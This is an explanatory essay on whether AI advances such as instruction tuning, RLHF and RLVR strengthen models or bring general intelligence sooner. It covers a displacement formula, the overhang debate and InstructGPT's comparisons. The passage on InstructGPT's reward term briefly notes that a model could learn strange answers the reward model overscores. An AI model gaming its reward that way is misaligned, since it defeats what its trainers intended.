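# Which AI research advances make models more powerful, and which bring general intelligence closer

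## Two effects of an AI advance: a stronger model and an earlier arrival

An advance in artificial intelligence (AI) research can make models more capable, and it can also bring forward the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work. Instruction tuning clearly made models more capable. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, wrote fluent text but often failed to do what a user asked. In 2022 OpenAI trained it further on examples of instructions followed well, and then on human judgements of its answers. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) puts the extra computation at about 0.31% of the original. The resulting model, InstructGPT, was far more useful, and OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way. Whether this training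 also brought AGI closer is disputed. In the discussion at *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one writer credits the human-feedback training with nearly everything that separated ChatGPT from GPT-3, while another thinks a set of good example dialogues would have produced much the same improvement.

### How developers build a language model

The first stage, and traditionally the most expensive, is pre-training. A language model is a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or part of one), and a training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. Repeating this over massive amounts of text gives the model broad knowledge and skills. But the model has only learned to continue text, so after "What is the capital of Peru?" it may well write more quiz questions instead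 of an answer. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing work, or compute, used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, cost about $50 million.

Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. One form of it, instruction tuning, trains the model further on a much smaller set of requests paired with good answers, so that by default the model answers a text instead of continuing it.

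Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains models on goals that people can judge but cannot easily write as a formula. The RLHF Book's lecture *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* gives the example of judging which of two backflips is better. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns by trial and error to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. This changes which of its possible answers the model tends to give, and in what style.

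Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program instead of a human to judge a model's answers, on tasks such as sums with known results or code that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. This mainly makes the model more reliable on long problems. The RLHF Book lecture links RLVR to the better reasoning of models like o1, which OpenAI released in 2024.

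Finally, tools and agent programs change what the model can look up and act on. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights, learned to call a calculator, a search engine and a calendar, using about 0.1% as much compute as its pre-training. It then beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. An agent program is ordinary code around the model that lets it hand sub-tasks to copies of itself, keep notes and retry after a mistake. It can leave the weights unchanged and still be expensive to run. Davidson and colleagues estimate that one such program made a model about 80 times more expensive to use on a coding test.

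### Two comparisons

A *capability-enhancing advance* lets a model do more, or do it better, for a given amount of training compute. Researchers can test for one by comparing a model that uses the technique with the same model without it. Davidson and colleagues express the difference as a compute-equivalent gain, the ratio *C′/C*. Here *C* is the compute used to train a model before the technique is added, and *C′* is the estimated compute that a model without the technique would need to match the improved score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions). A gain of 5 means that the technique raised the score as much as five times the training compute would have. The model may not improve as much on other tasks, since learning to use a calculator helps with arithmetic, while extra pre-training helps with nearly everything. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* instead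 describes software progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability.

The comparison does not depend on where an ability came from. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, needs no extra training, yet Davidson and colleagues put its gain above 9 on many benchmarks. Some of that gain is elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability it already has. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that no clear line separates eliciting old capabilities from discovering new ones, because once chain-of-thought prompting became public, laboratories began training models to reason that way and the models improved again. The first label applies in either case, because the model does more with the technique than without it.

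A *timeline-shortening advance* is one without which general intelligence would arrive later. Measuring this effect means comparing the actual history of the field with an alternative that starts out the same, except that the advance is missing until somebody else finds it. If general intelligence arrives at date *T₁* in the actual history and *T₀* in the alternative, the advance shortened the timeline by *T₀ − T₁*. Nobody can observe the alternative history, and by most definitions general intelligence has not yet arrived in the actual one, so the evidence is always indirect and any estimate is a shift in a range of probable dates.

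An advance's effect on a model's strength can differ greatly from its effect on when general intelligence arrives. Suppose general intelligence requires a certain technique, and a rival laboratory would have found it eight months later. Even though the technique is essential, discovering it early probably brought general intelligence forward by eight months at most. A benchmark gain doesn't show how soon the rival would have found the technique.

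People also answer the two questions differently about the same models. In a comment on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), Thane Ruthenis called the rapid progress "indisputable" but denied that it was progress towards AGI. He had been using the language models of mid-2025 for mathematics and coding, had found them weaker than expected, and was surer than before that such models would not scale to general intelligence. His assessment of those models is dated, but his distinction between rapid progress and progress towards AGI is coherent.

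Both are working labels rather than established categories. Discussions of AI safety more often use the term "capabilities research", which can refer to either effect. *A note about differential technological development* comes close to treating the second effect, earlier arrival, separately. It rejects the common defence that research is good on balance if it advances alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) more than it advances capabilities. In its simplified model, the scarce resource is serial time, the years available for work that has to happen in sequence, and research does harm by using up those years.

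### A provisional sorting

An advance can have both effects, only one of them, or neither. The table gives a candidate for each of the four cases. All four placements are provisional, and some are better supported than others.

| | Brings general intelligence forward | Leaves the date about the same |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a model stronger | Both: RLVR on mathematics and code | Power only: expert-written training data for one occupation |
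| Leaves current models as they are | Date only: cheaper or better-run experiments | Neither: a watermark that identifies text as machine-made |

More efficient experiments are the clearest reason to label the two effects separately. A tool that catches a subtle bug before a large training run doesn't improve any model now in use, but it lets the next model arrive sooner. In the interviews behind Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers named better experimental design, fewer subtle bugs and faster analysis of results among the possible gains. They also said that large experiments need scarce compute and take time to run however well a team plans them, and that small experiments cannot always replace them because some new algorithms work only at large scale. More efficient experiments shorten the timeline only if they ease whatever is limiting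 research.

RLVR is listed under "both" partly because of the same mechanism. The Forethought interviews suggest that writing code is the largest part of the work in small experiments. A technique that makes models better programmers therefore speeds up those experiments, as well as improving the model itself. The effect is plausible, but there is little indication of how many months sooner it would bring general intelligence.

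The "power only" candidate rests on an argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, a post by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Companies pay specialists to write out, step by step, how they do their work, and then train models to imitate the record. The post compares this to the expert systems of earlier decades, in which specialists' rules were coded directly. It argues that a model that needs such elaborate material for each job still lacks the core ability to learn that a general intelligence must have. This treats the need for the data as a sign that general intelligence will arrive later, but it doesn't show that the data has no effect on when it arrives. Revenue from a model that does accountancy well could fund research into learning itself and so bring the arrival forward, which would move the example one cell to the left.

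Instruction tuning belongs in the top row. Its column is what people dispute.

### Definitions of general intelligence

The columns also depend on how artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it again independently in 2001. Definitions have multiplied since. *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet Huxiu, compares four of them (OpenAI's, Google DeepMind's, Anthropic's and that of the researcher François Chollet) and finds that they lead to contradictory conclusions about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

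OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits this into two requirements, breadth across kinds of work and the autonomy to do it without constant direction. Under this definition, expert-written training data is a straightforward route to AGI, because a model trained on data from enough occupations would meet the threshold. Chollet instead defines AGI by how efficiently a system acquires new skills that its makers did not train into it. By that standard, the same data brings AGI almost no closer, however much money the model earns.

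In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) measure AI models against a well-educated adult. They adapt psychologists' tests for people and group them into ten abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience.

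Which advances matter then depends on how one combines the ten scores. GPT-5's scores, out of ten, were 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3. If a new technique raised the zero for memory storage to 5, the total would rise from 57 to 62, and a five-point gain in vision would add exactly as much. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to this kind of averaging because excellence in one ability can hide the complete absence of another. One stricter rule is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores as fractions and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the whole result zero. Under this rule, the gain in vision would leave GPT-5 at zero, while the gain in memory would raise it to about 57%, making memory the decisive advance. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that the total has this weakness, and they recommend publishing all ten scores along with it.

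Researchers also disagree about whether to count tools as part of an AI system's intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues call a search tool attached to a forgetful model a "contortion", because it hides a missing ability and can mislead people about when AGI will arrive. Burnell and colleagues, whose framework compares AI systems with a representative sample of adults on ten mental faculties, would test the whole system with its built-in tools. They admit that this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. The surrounding program can greatly affect a test result. Business Standard reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments, in the standard set-up, and 99.9% in one that let it keep its own reasoning from one move to the next. The weights were the same in both. If the surrounding program counts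 as part of the intelligence, better agent programs bring AGI nearer almost by definition. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that AGI may even arrive as societies of agents whose joint abilities exceed those of any one model. In that case, its arrival date would depend heavily on methods for coordinating agents.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, defines general intelligence as the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed an "Einstein Test", in which a system is trained only on knowledge available up to 1911 to see whether it derives general relativity by itself (The Free Press Journal, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, 2026). He names continual learning, memory and more dependable reasoning among the missing pieces (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level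 AI could arrive by 2028*, 2026). Under his definition, these areas are the first place to look for advances that would bring general intelligence closer.

After the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI that he personally thinks "we're there". If he is right, no further advance can bring AGI closer. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that he specified no definition, test or threshold, which makes the claim hard to assess.

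Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, see this confusion as a reason to drop the goal. They argue that a shared word creates an illusion of consensus among people who want different things, and that researchers should pursue several specific goals instead. Their concern also applies to forecasts of when AGI will arrive. One remedy is to name a narrower milestone. Hendrycks and colleagues list several that could come before or after AGI, including "Recursive AI", which can carry out all of AI research and development without human input, and "Replacement AI", which does almost every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. A technique that makes models better at designing and running machine-learning experiments could bring Recursive AI much closer while doing little directly for the physical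 tasks Replacement AI must do, such as repairing a roof.

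## Arguments about how an advance could change the date

A technique can bring any milestone forward only by acting on something that delays it. Sometimes the obstacle is a missing ability. If general intelligence requires a model to keep learning from experience, and ordinary training never produces this ability at any scale, then the milestone can't be reached until someone finds a method that does. Other techniques make all training compute more effective. The standard example is the transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that most large language models still use.

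A technique that makes models useful to the public can also bring in revenue and draw investors, students and rival companies into the field. But money takes a while to turn into progress. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the lead time of Meta's planned Hyperion data centre at four to five years, and that of a major upgrade to a chip factory at about two. In the comments on his *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, suggests asking how many dollars a product moved forward in time, and how far. Money that would have come a year later anyway counts for much less than money that would otherwise never have come.

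Finally, a technique can speed up research itself, for instance by making experiments cheaper. If better models then help build still better ones, the speedup compounds and the simple arithmetic below no longer applies.

### The displacement formula

A general gain in efficiency is the easiest of these effects to express as a change in the date. Forecasters often combine physical compute and algorithmic efficiency into one quantity, *effective compute*. A laboratory that doubles its chips and finds a method that needs half the compute for the same result quadruples its effective compute.

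Suppose that effective compute grows by a factor *g* every year and that general intelligence arrives when it reaches some threshold. A technique with a general compute-equivalent gain of *m* multiplies effective compute by *m* at once. A world that never finds the technique has to wait for ordinary growth to supply the same factor. That takes *t* years, where *gᵗ* = *m*, so

*t* = ln *m* / ln *g*

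If physical compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, then *g* = 15, and a technique with *m* = 5 shifts the date by 1.61 / 2.71, or about 0.6 years. The formula doesn't include the threshold, so under these assumptions the shift is about seven months whether general intelligence is five years away or fifty.

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, writes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that every leading AI company regularly finds such multipliers, often of about 1.2, sometimes 2, and occasionally about 10. The table converts these values of *m* into months.

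| Gain *m* | *g* = 15 | *g* = 7.5 | *g* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.8 months | 1.1 months | 2.0 months |
| 2 | 3.1 months | 4.1 months | 7.6 months |
| 5 | 7.1 months | 9.6 months | 17.6 months |
| 10 | 10.2 months | 13.7 months | 25.2 months |

The same discovery saves more time in a slower field, because ordinary growth would take longer to match it. The middle column roughly matches a slowdown that may already be under way. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI's data-centre capacity tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, and the company's forecast implies growth of about 2.5 times a year to 2027. Capacity in gigawatts is only a rough stand-in for training compute, but multiplying 2.5 by a threefold yearly gain from algorithms gives combined growth of 7.5 times a year. In the last column, physical compute stays constant and only algorithms improve.

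The choice of *g* has already caused some confusion about the transformer. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimate its compute-equivalent gain at 7.2, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7. They compare the logarithm of this gain with the logarithm of all algorithmic gains over nine years and conclude that the transformer was worth "nearly two years of algorithmic progress". That figure counts only algorithms, so it overstates how far behind the field would be without the transformer, because physical compute was also doubling about every six months. With compute growing fourfold a year and algorithms almost threefold, *g* is near 12 and the formula gives a delay of about 0.8 years, or between 0.5 and 1.5 years across the confidence interval. Ho and colleagues add that their estimate could be too low if the transformer also made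 it worthwhile to train on so much more compute. In that case the transformer raised *g* as well as supplying *m*.

The formula also assumes that laboratories use a saving to build a stronger model instead of keeping the money. Amodei says that companies do put the whole saving into training smarter models, and typically spend more than before, because a more intelligent model is so valuable.

### Counterfactual timing, narrow gains and double counting

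If one group had not discovered a technique, a rival would usually have found it some number of years, *d*, later. From then on, the available method and, in the simple model, the effective compute would be the same as if the first group had found it. The early discovery therefore changes the date of general intelligence only if that milestone falls within those *d* years, or if the head start has lasting effects, such as data centres begun earlier or further discoveries that build on the technique.

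*d* was probably short for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and Amodei says the Chinese company DeepSeek had "essentially" replicated it by January 2025 with its model R1. He explains that companies were still spending little on this stage of training, so anyone with a good pre-trained model could afford to try it.

The delay is harder to judge for RLHF. Christiano holds that the method was always going to arrive, and that this became more certain as models improved. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objects in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF pipeline before ChatGPT. He excludes Anthropic because many of the same people worked there. Conjecture, an AI safety company, likewise argues that an idea that looks obvious in hindsight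 could have gone unused for years, because few researchers in the field worked at the frontier and they felt little commercial pressure before ChatGPT. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which it says a small group around the text game AI Dungeon knew about long before the wider field did.

A commenter on Conjecture's post disputes the example, arguing that chain-of-thought prompting became popular when models became capable enough to benefit from it, and that laboratories would have tried it on mathematics problems anyway. The early history of RLHF fits this pattern. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano recalls a 2017 prototype built on LSTMs, an older type of network, that did not look promising enough to scale up. Finding an idea before models are capable enough to use it gains little time. Nate Soares, an AI alignment researcher, argues that finding a mainstream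 idea early also changes little, because somebody else will probably have it within months or a few years. He thinks an unusual idea will probably lead nowhere but could shorten the timeline a great deal if it works.

The second correction concerns *m*. The formula needs a gain that holds across the abilities general intelligence requires, but researchers usually measure gains on one benchmark at a time. In one case Davidson and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model further on carefully cleaned scientific and mathematical text, then had it answer each question many times and submitted its most common answer. The gain was above 2,000 on two mathematics benchmarks but only above 6 on two broader science and engineering ones. With *g* = 15, the first figure would imply a change in the date of at least 2.8 years, and the second a change of about eight months. Neither is a believable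 estimate of the effect on general intelligence. Gains may also fail to add up when developers combine techniques, and Davidson and colleagues leave open how gains change with larger models.

Occasionally the error is in the opposite direction. If a technique adds an ability that no amount of extra compute would produce, *m* has no finite value. The shift in the date then depends on how long others would have taken to find the technique, and on whether another missing ability would have delayed general intelligence anyway.

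Double counting is mainly a danger for forecasters, because the threefold yearly improvement in algorithms is made up of discoveries like this one. Someone who already expects that improvement shouldn't bring the forecast forward by another 0.6 years on hearing of a new technique with *m* = 5. If the technique were the whole of the year's algorithmic progress, it would exceed the trend by a factor of 5/3, which would bring the date forward by about ten weeks. Amodei makes a similar argument about DeepSeek-V3, the pre-trained model underneath R1, whose low training cost had startled investors. He guesses that the cost of reaching a given level falls about fourfold a year, and judges V3 to be about a factor of two behind the best American models on the same curve. It would therefore be "on trend" for V3 to cost roughly eight times less to train than those models did a year earlier. Amodei runs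 a competitor and the estimates are his own, but the reasoning is sound.

A smooth trend can still mislead. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the change from LSTMs to transformers. A forecast based on the average rate spreads the gains from such discoveries evenly over the years. To estimate how AI would have progressed without the transformer, one first has to remove its contribution from *g*.

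### Whether a head start grows or shrinks

Conjecture claims that a head start grows over time, whereas in the formula its length stays constant. It argues that progress often looks exponential before a line of research runs out, so a small early push has large consequences later. Its hypothetical graph shows two exponential curves, one of which is raised slightly near the beginning and reaches a lethal level of AI well before the other.

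The mathematics of exponential growth doesn't support this. If *C* stands for capability and *k* is a constant, exponential growth means

*dC/dt* = *kC*

Multiplying *C* by *m* at any moment leaves the curve *m* times higher from then on. The gap in capability widens every year, but the gap in time is always ln *m* / *k*, which is the displacement formula with *k* = ln *g*. A critic in the discussion of Conjecture's post makes the same objection, arguing that one need only estimate how long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same progress, and that compounding adds nothing to the estimate. Others noticed that the raised curve ends about twice as high as the original, so the "small" increase in the graph was equivalent to doubling all progress up to that point.

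Conjecture replied that it had drawn the graph only to remind readers that effects compound. Its example was a discovery that brings in an extra $2 billion of investment, which grows at 20% a year and adds far more than $2 billion after ten years. The sum would be about $12 billion. But if all other investment in AI also grows by 20% a year, the extra remains the same fraction of the total, and the shift in the date does not change.

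A different growth law would vindicate the claim. One commenter mentions hyperbolic growth, in which capability speeds up its own growth more than proportionally. A simple version is

*dC/dt* = *kC*²

In this model, capability becomes unboundedly large after a finite time, 1/(*kC*), so a 10% increase in *C* cuts the remaining time by about 9%. That is 1.8 years if twenty years remain, and less than six months if five remain. Under exponential growth with *g* = 15, the same increase brings the date forward by about thirteen days whenever it happens. Early accelerations therefore shorten the remaining time by much more than later ones only if AI progress strongly speeds up further AI progress, and Conjecture's post offers no evidence that it does.

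Christiano expects the head start to shrink. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he argues that holding RLHF back would have created an overhang. People would have underestimated AI systems for longer, and progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once they noticed. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines overhang as the extent to which leading laboratories could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* points out that a pause followed by a sudden leap could be worse than steady growth, because safety researchers would have less time with the most advanced models and society would have less time to adjust.

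This argument depends on how much of the lost time the field would make up. One defender of the view, in the replies to Conjecture, guesses that making AI look a year more advanced today brings the overall timeline forward by half a year. The rest of the effect disappears because investment still has to build up, chips have to improve and new researchers need training. The long lead times for data centres support this up to a point. They also count against it, because an impressive product can persuade a company to start building a year sooner, and the data centre will then normally be ready a year sooner.

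There is little historical evidence that technologies catch up after a pause. If a laboratory stops making its training runs larger and later resumes, *Cruxes for overhang* places the outcome "somewhere in the middle" between growth at the old rate and a full recovery. AI Impacts looked for other technologies that had leapt forward after a pause and found none. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* later reported a possible exception in naval tonnage between the world wars. The US navy's tonnage seems to show an overhang, and perhaps the Italian navy's does too, but those of the other great powers do not. One commenter doubts that other technologies are a good guide to AI, because most are limited by research into the technology itself. AI may depend more on compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause.

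Another preliminary result points against catching up. A commenter from AI Impacts, writing under Conjecture's post, describes unpublished work that found no tendency for progress to slow after an unusually large advance. Such a slowdown would be expected if a steady underlying trend governed the field. The commenter warns that the dataset was small and the statistics far from rigorous.

Fast recovery from a delay is more plausible for a single technique that takes few resources than for a whole field after a long pause. The web, for example, was a missing piece that spread quickly once it appeared. In Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), Steve Newman recalls that people already had computers, modems and connections to online services when it arrived. RLHF similarly needed little beyond a strong pre-trained model and a team that could run it. A laboratory that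 adopted it two years late could probably have applied it to its best model within months.

Such a laboratory could not as easily have recovered the money and attention that an earlier product had already attracted. Conjecture's claim is most convincing on this point. One commenter argues that closing an overhang early does no harm only if somebody is almost certain to close it anyway and the demonstration does not draw in more spending or lead to further discoveries. RLHF may well meet the first condition, but ChatGPT plainly failed the second. Christiano and Habryka both accept that ChatGPT's release brought general intelligence closer, though their estimates of how much closer differ by weeks.

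### Capability gains from safety research

RLHF began as a safety project, and the dispute over it is partly about whether safety researchers should avoid work that makes models stronger. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) use the term *capabilities externalities* for capability gains that are a side effect of safety work. They compare two models that are both safer than a starting model, A. Model B is no more capable than A, while model C is more capable, and this extra capability is the externality. They consider C's overall effect on safety less clear than B's, because more intelligence can help a model avoid mistakes but can also make a harmful model more dangerous.

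Hendrycks and Mazeika's main example is training on user preferences. People who rate summaries, computer code or answers to questions tend to prefer the work of a more capable model, so training towards their ratings can raise general capabilities, even when researchers describe it as teaching a model human values. Hendrycks and Mazeika would rather have models learn values that do not depend on the task, such as the worth of friendship or knowledge. They also distinguish two ways a model can become more truthful. It can know more, which is a gain in capability, or it can be more honest and better calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. They recommend work on honesty and calibration, and ask researchers to report a method's effect on general capabilities as well as on safety.

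This would show whether a safety method strengthens a model, but not how much earlier general intelligence would arrive as a result. In one reply to Conjecture, the writer estimates the harm from that speed-up using three rough guesses. *A* is the fraction of AI researchers who work on safety, perhaps 1% to 10%. *B* is how much they speed up capabilities relative to working on them directly, perhaps 10%. *C* is how much worse it is to bring capabilities forward by a month than it is good to bring safety research forward by a month, perhaps ten times. *A* × *B* × *C* is then 1% to 10% of the value of the safety work, so on these guesses the harm is real but minor. The writer concedes that many people in AI safety would put *B* nearer 100%, or even 1,000% for good alignment work. At 100%, the harm is 10% to 100% of the benefit, and at 1,000% it equals or exceeds the benefit. *B* most needs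 evidence, but nobody in the exchange measures it.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argues that the downside is worth accepting because safety researchers learn from building things. He says it is hard to study the deeper failures of a method that nobody has made work, and even harder to persuade other people that those failures matter. More ambitious proposals also need many of the same parts. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue before a human judge, and they still have to learn from human judgements that are expensive to collect.

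Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many neglected safety problems need no further advance in capabilities, and that safety researchers can let the rest of the field make models stronger and then study the results. Christiano concedes something similar in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He had expected debate and related methods to start working on one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. He thinks the most compelling argument against the value of his early work is that researchers could have waited until others developed RLHF anyway. But the advice to wait assumes that others will soon make the same advance. If they will, a safety researcher who makes it first also does little to change the date.

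### Why a few months might matter

Soares gives a reason to care about even a small shift in the date. In his toy model, making an AGI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that many people can do at once, so 180 researchers could finish them in five years. The other 100 are four problems that can be worked on in parallel, but each takes 25 years no matter how many people work on it.

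If AGI is 26 years away, a technique that brings it forward by two years leaves only 24, and all four problems are still unsolved when it arrives. That is fatal even if the technique also completes the other 900 person-years of work overnight. The seven-month shift from the earlier illustration would do no harm in this case, because it leaves 25.4 years, but it would be fatal if AGI were 25.5 years away. In this model, a shift does no harm unless it pushes the remaining time below a threshold, and nobody knows where that threshold lies.

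One assumption of the model is that more people cannot speed up a large part of alignment research. Soares supports this with examples from the history of science. He thinks some advances, such as general relativity, needed one person to rethink a subject over several years, and others needed a new generation free of the old concepts. A commenter on Conjecture's post rejects the contrast between serial alignment research and parallel capabilities research, and objects that Soares gives no real evidence for it. His examples make it plausible that some research is serial, but they don't show how much of alignment research is, and capabilities research may also depend on slow conceptual steps.

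Christiano's position implies that losing a year now is less harmful than losing one near the end. He expects most effective safety work to happen once researchers have systems close enough to danger to display the failures in question, so in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* he cares most about lengthening that late period. The defender of the overhang argument who guessed that a year's acceleration shortens the timeline by half a year also calculates that the trade breaks even if later years are worth twice as much as present ones, because the half-year recovered later then makes up for the year lost now. Soares would still consider that trade a loss, because a 25-year problem needs the early years as much as the late ones.

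## Controlled comparisons of instruction tuning and human feedback

The displacement formula needs a value for *m*, the factor by which a technique multiplies the effect of training compute. The most direct way to estimate *m* is a controlled comparison. Researchers apply the technique to one copy of a base model, which has had only pre-training, and then give the tuned and untouched copies the same test. Both copies have the same architecture and pre-training, so any difference in their scores should come from the technique.

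The result still depends on how the researchers test the two copies and how the answers are marked. A base model often does much better if the prompt begins with a few solved examples (few-shot prompting), so giving it only the question makes the technique look more powerful. Answers to a mathematics problem can be checked against the one correct answer, whereas a person choosing the better of two essays may respond to tone and layout.

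### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied instruction tuning and RLHF to GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion weights. The training had three steps. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgements.

The contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some from the contractors themselves. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to predict these answers token by token, a step called instruction tuning.

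Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and from such pairs a second model, the reward model, learned to give every answer a score. If two answers have scores *a* and *b*, the predicted probability that a person prefers the answer with score *a* is

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*ᵇ⁻ᵃ)

When two responses have equal reward scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. A one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring response to about 73%. People's preferences are only partly predictable, and the contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. In a separate check, reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by contractors whose rankings were not in the training data.

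In the reinforcement learning step, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, many of them several times. The reward for each answer was

*R* = *r* − *β* log(*π* / *π*₀)

Here *r* is the reward model's score, *π* is the probability the language model now gives to the answer, *π*₀ is the probability it gave before this step began, and *β* is a small constant. The second term lowers the reward when an answer has become much more likely during this step. Without it, the language model could learn to give strange answers that the reward model scores too highly.

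OpenAI also mixed ordinary pre-training text into this step, eight passages for every answer, because early versions had become worse at some standard language tests. Training the largest model this way took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, about 1.6% of the 3,640 used to pre-train GPT-3. (One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day.) This share is roughly five times the 0.31% that Davidson and colleagues estimate. Their calculation leaves out the added text, which probably explains most of the difference.

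### Preferences and test scores

Raters compared answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the answers of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. Giving GPT-3 a good few-shot prompt reduced this to 71%.

Ouyang and colleagues checked two possible sources of bias. Contractors who had supplied no training data had much the same preferences as those who had. The test prompts might also have favoured InstructGPT, since customers had written them for earlier instruction-tuned models, but prompts written for GPT-3 gave similar results.

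The study also separates the effect of RLHF from that of instruction tuning. Raters preferred the full InstructGPT to a version trained only on the demonstrations about 73% of the time. The choice of training tasks mattered too. The researchers tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Raters preferred InstructGPT to each of these models in nearly four out of five comparisons. The public collections lean towards classification and short factual answers, which made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

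Results on standard language tests were more mixed. The table compares three versions of the model with 175 billion weights.

| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF without the added text | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful and informative answers (TruthfulQA) | 25.1% | 75.2% | 68.9% |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 78.1% | 74.3% | 80.7% |
| Questions about a passage (SQuADv2) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
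| Questions that need counting or arithmetic (DROP) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

The scores in the last three rows measure, from 0 to 100, how closely the model's words match a reference answer. InstructGPT's score on DROP was almost half lower than GPT-3's, mostly because tuning changed how the model answers by default. With a few solved examples in the prompt, InstructGPT scored 33.3 against GPT-3's 35.3, and the two were level on SQuADv2. Raw scores from before and after tuning can therefore understate what a tuned model can do, as they can for a base model.

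### Expressing the gain in training compute

A percentage of raters and a score on DROP have no common unit. Davidson and colleagues convert both into a compute-equivalent gain in four steps:

1. Measure the score *p* of a model trained with compute *C* and without the technique.
2. Measure the score *p\** of a model trained with the same compute and with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute *C′* that a model without the technique would need to reach *p\**.
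4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

Davidson and colleagues used published results rather than running their own experiments. They looked for cases where a small model with a technique beat a larger model without it. The larger model's training compute divided by the smaller model's is then a lower bound on the gain from the technique. All versions of GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, so their training compute is proportional to their number of weights. When a tuned model with 1.3 billion weights beats an untuned one with 175 billion, the gain is more than 130-fold.

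For following instructions, however, they report a gain above 3,900. They judge that instruction tuning improved the preference ratings by more than a thirtyfold increase in size would have, and that RLHF then improved them by more than a further 130-fold increase would have. The figure of 3,900 appears to be 30 times 130, but a footnote to the same passage multiplies 4 by 130 and gets 520. Multiplying the gains is doubtful because they may overlap. They call the figure overly optimistic, since the training targeted the same kind of preference that the raters expressed.

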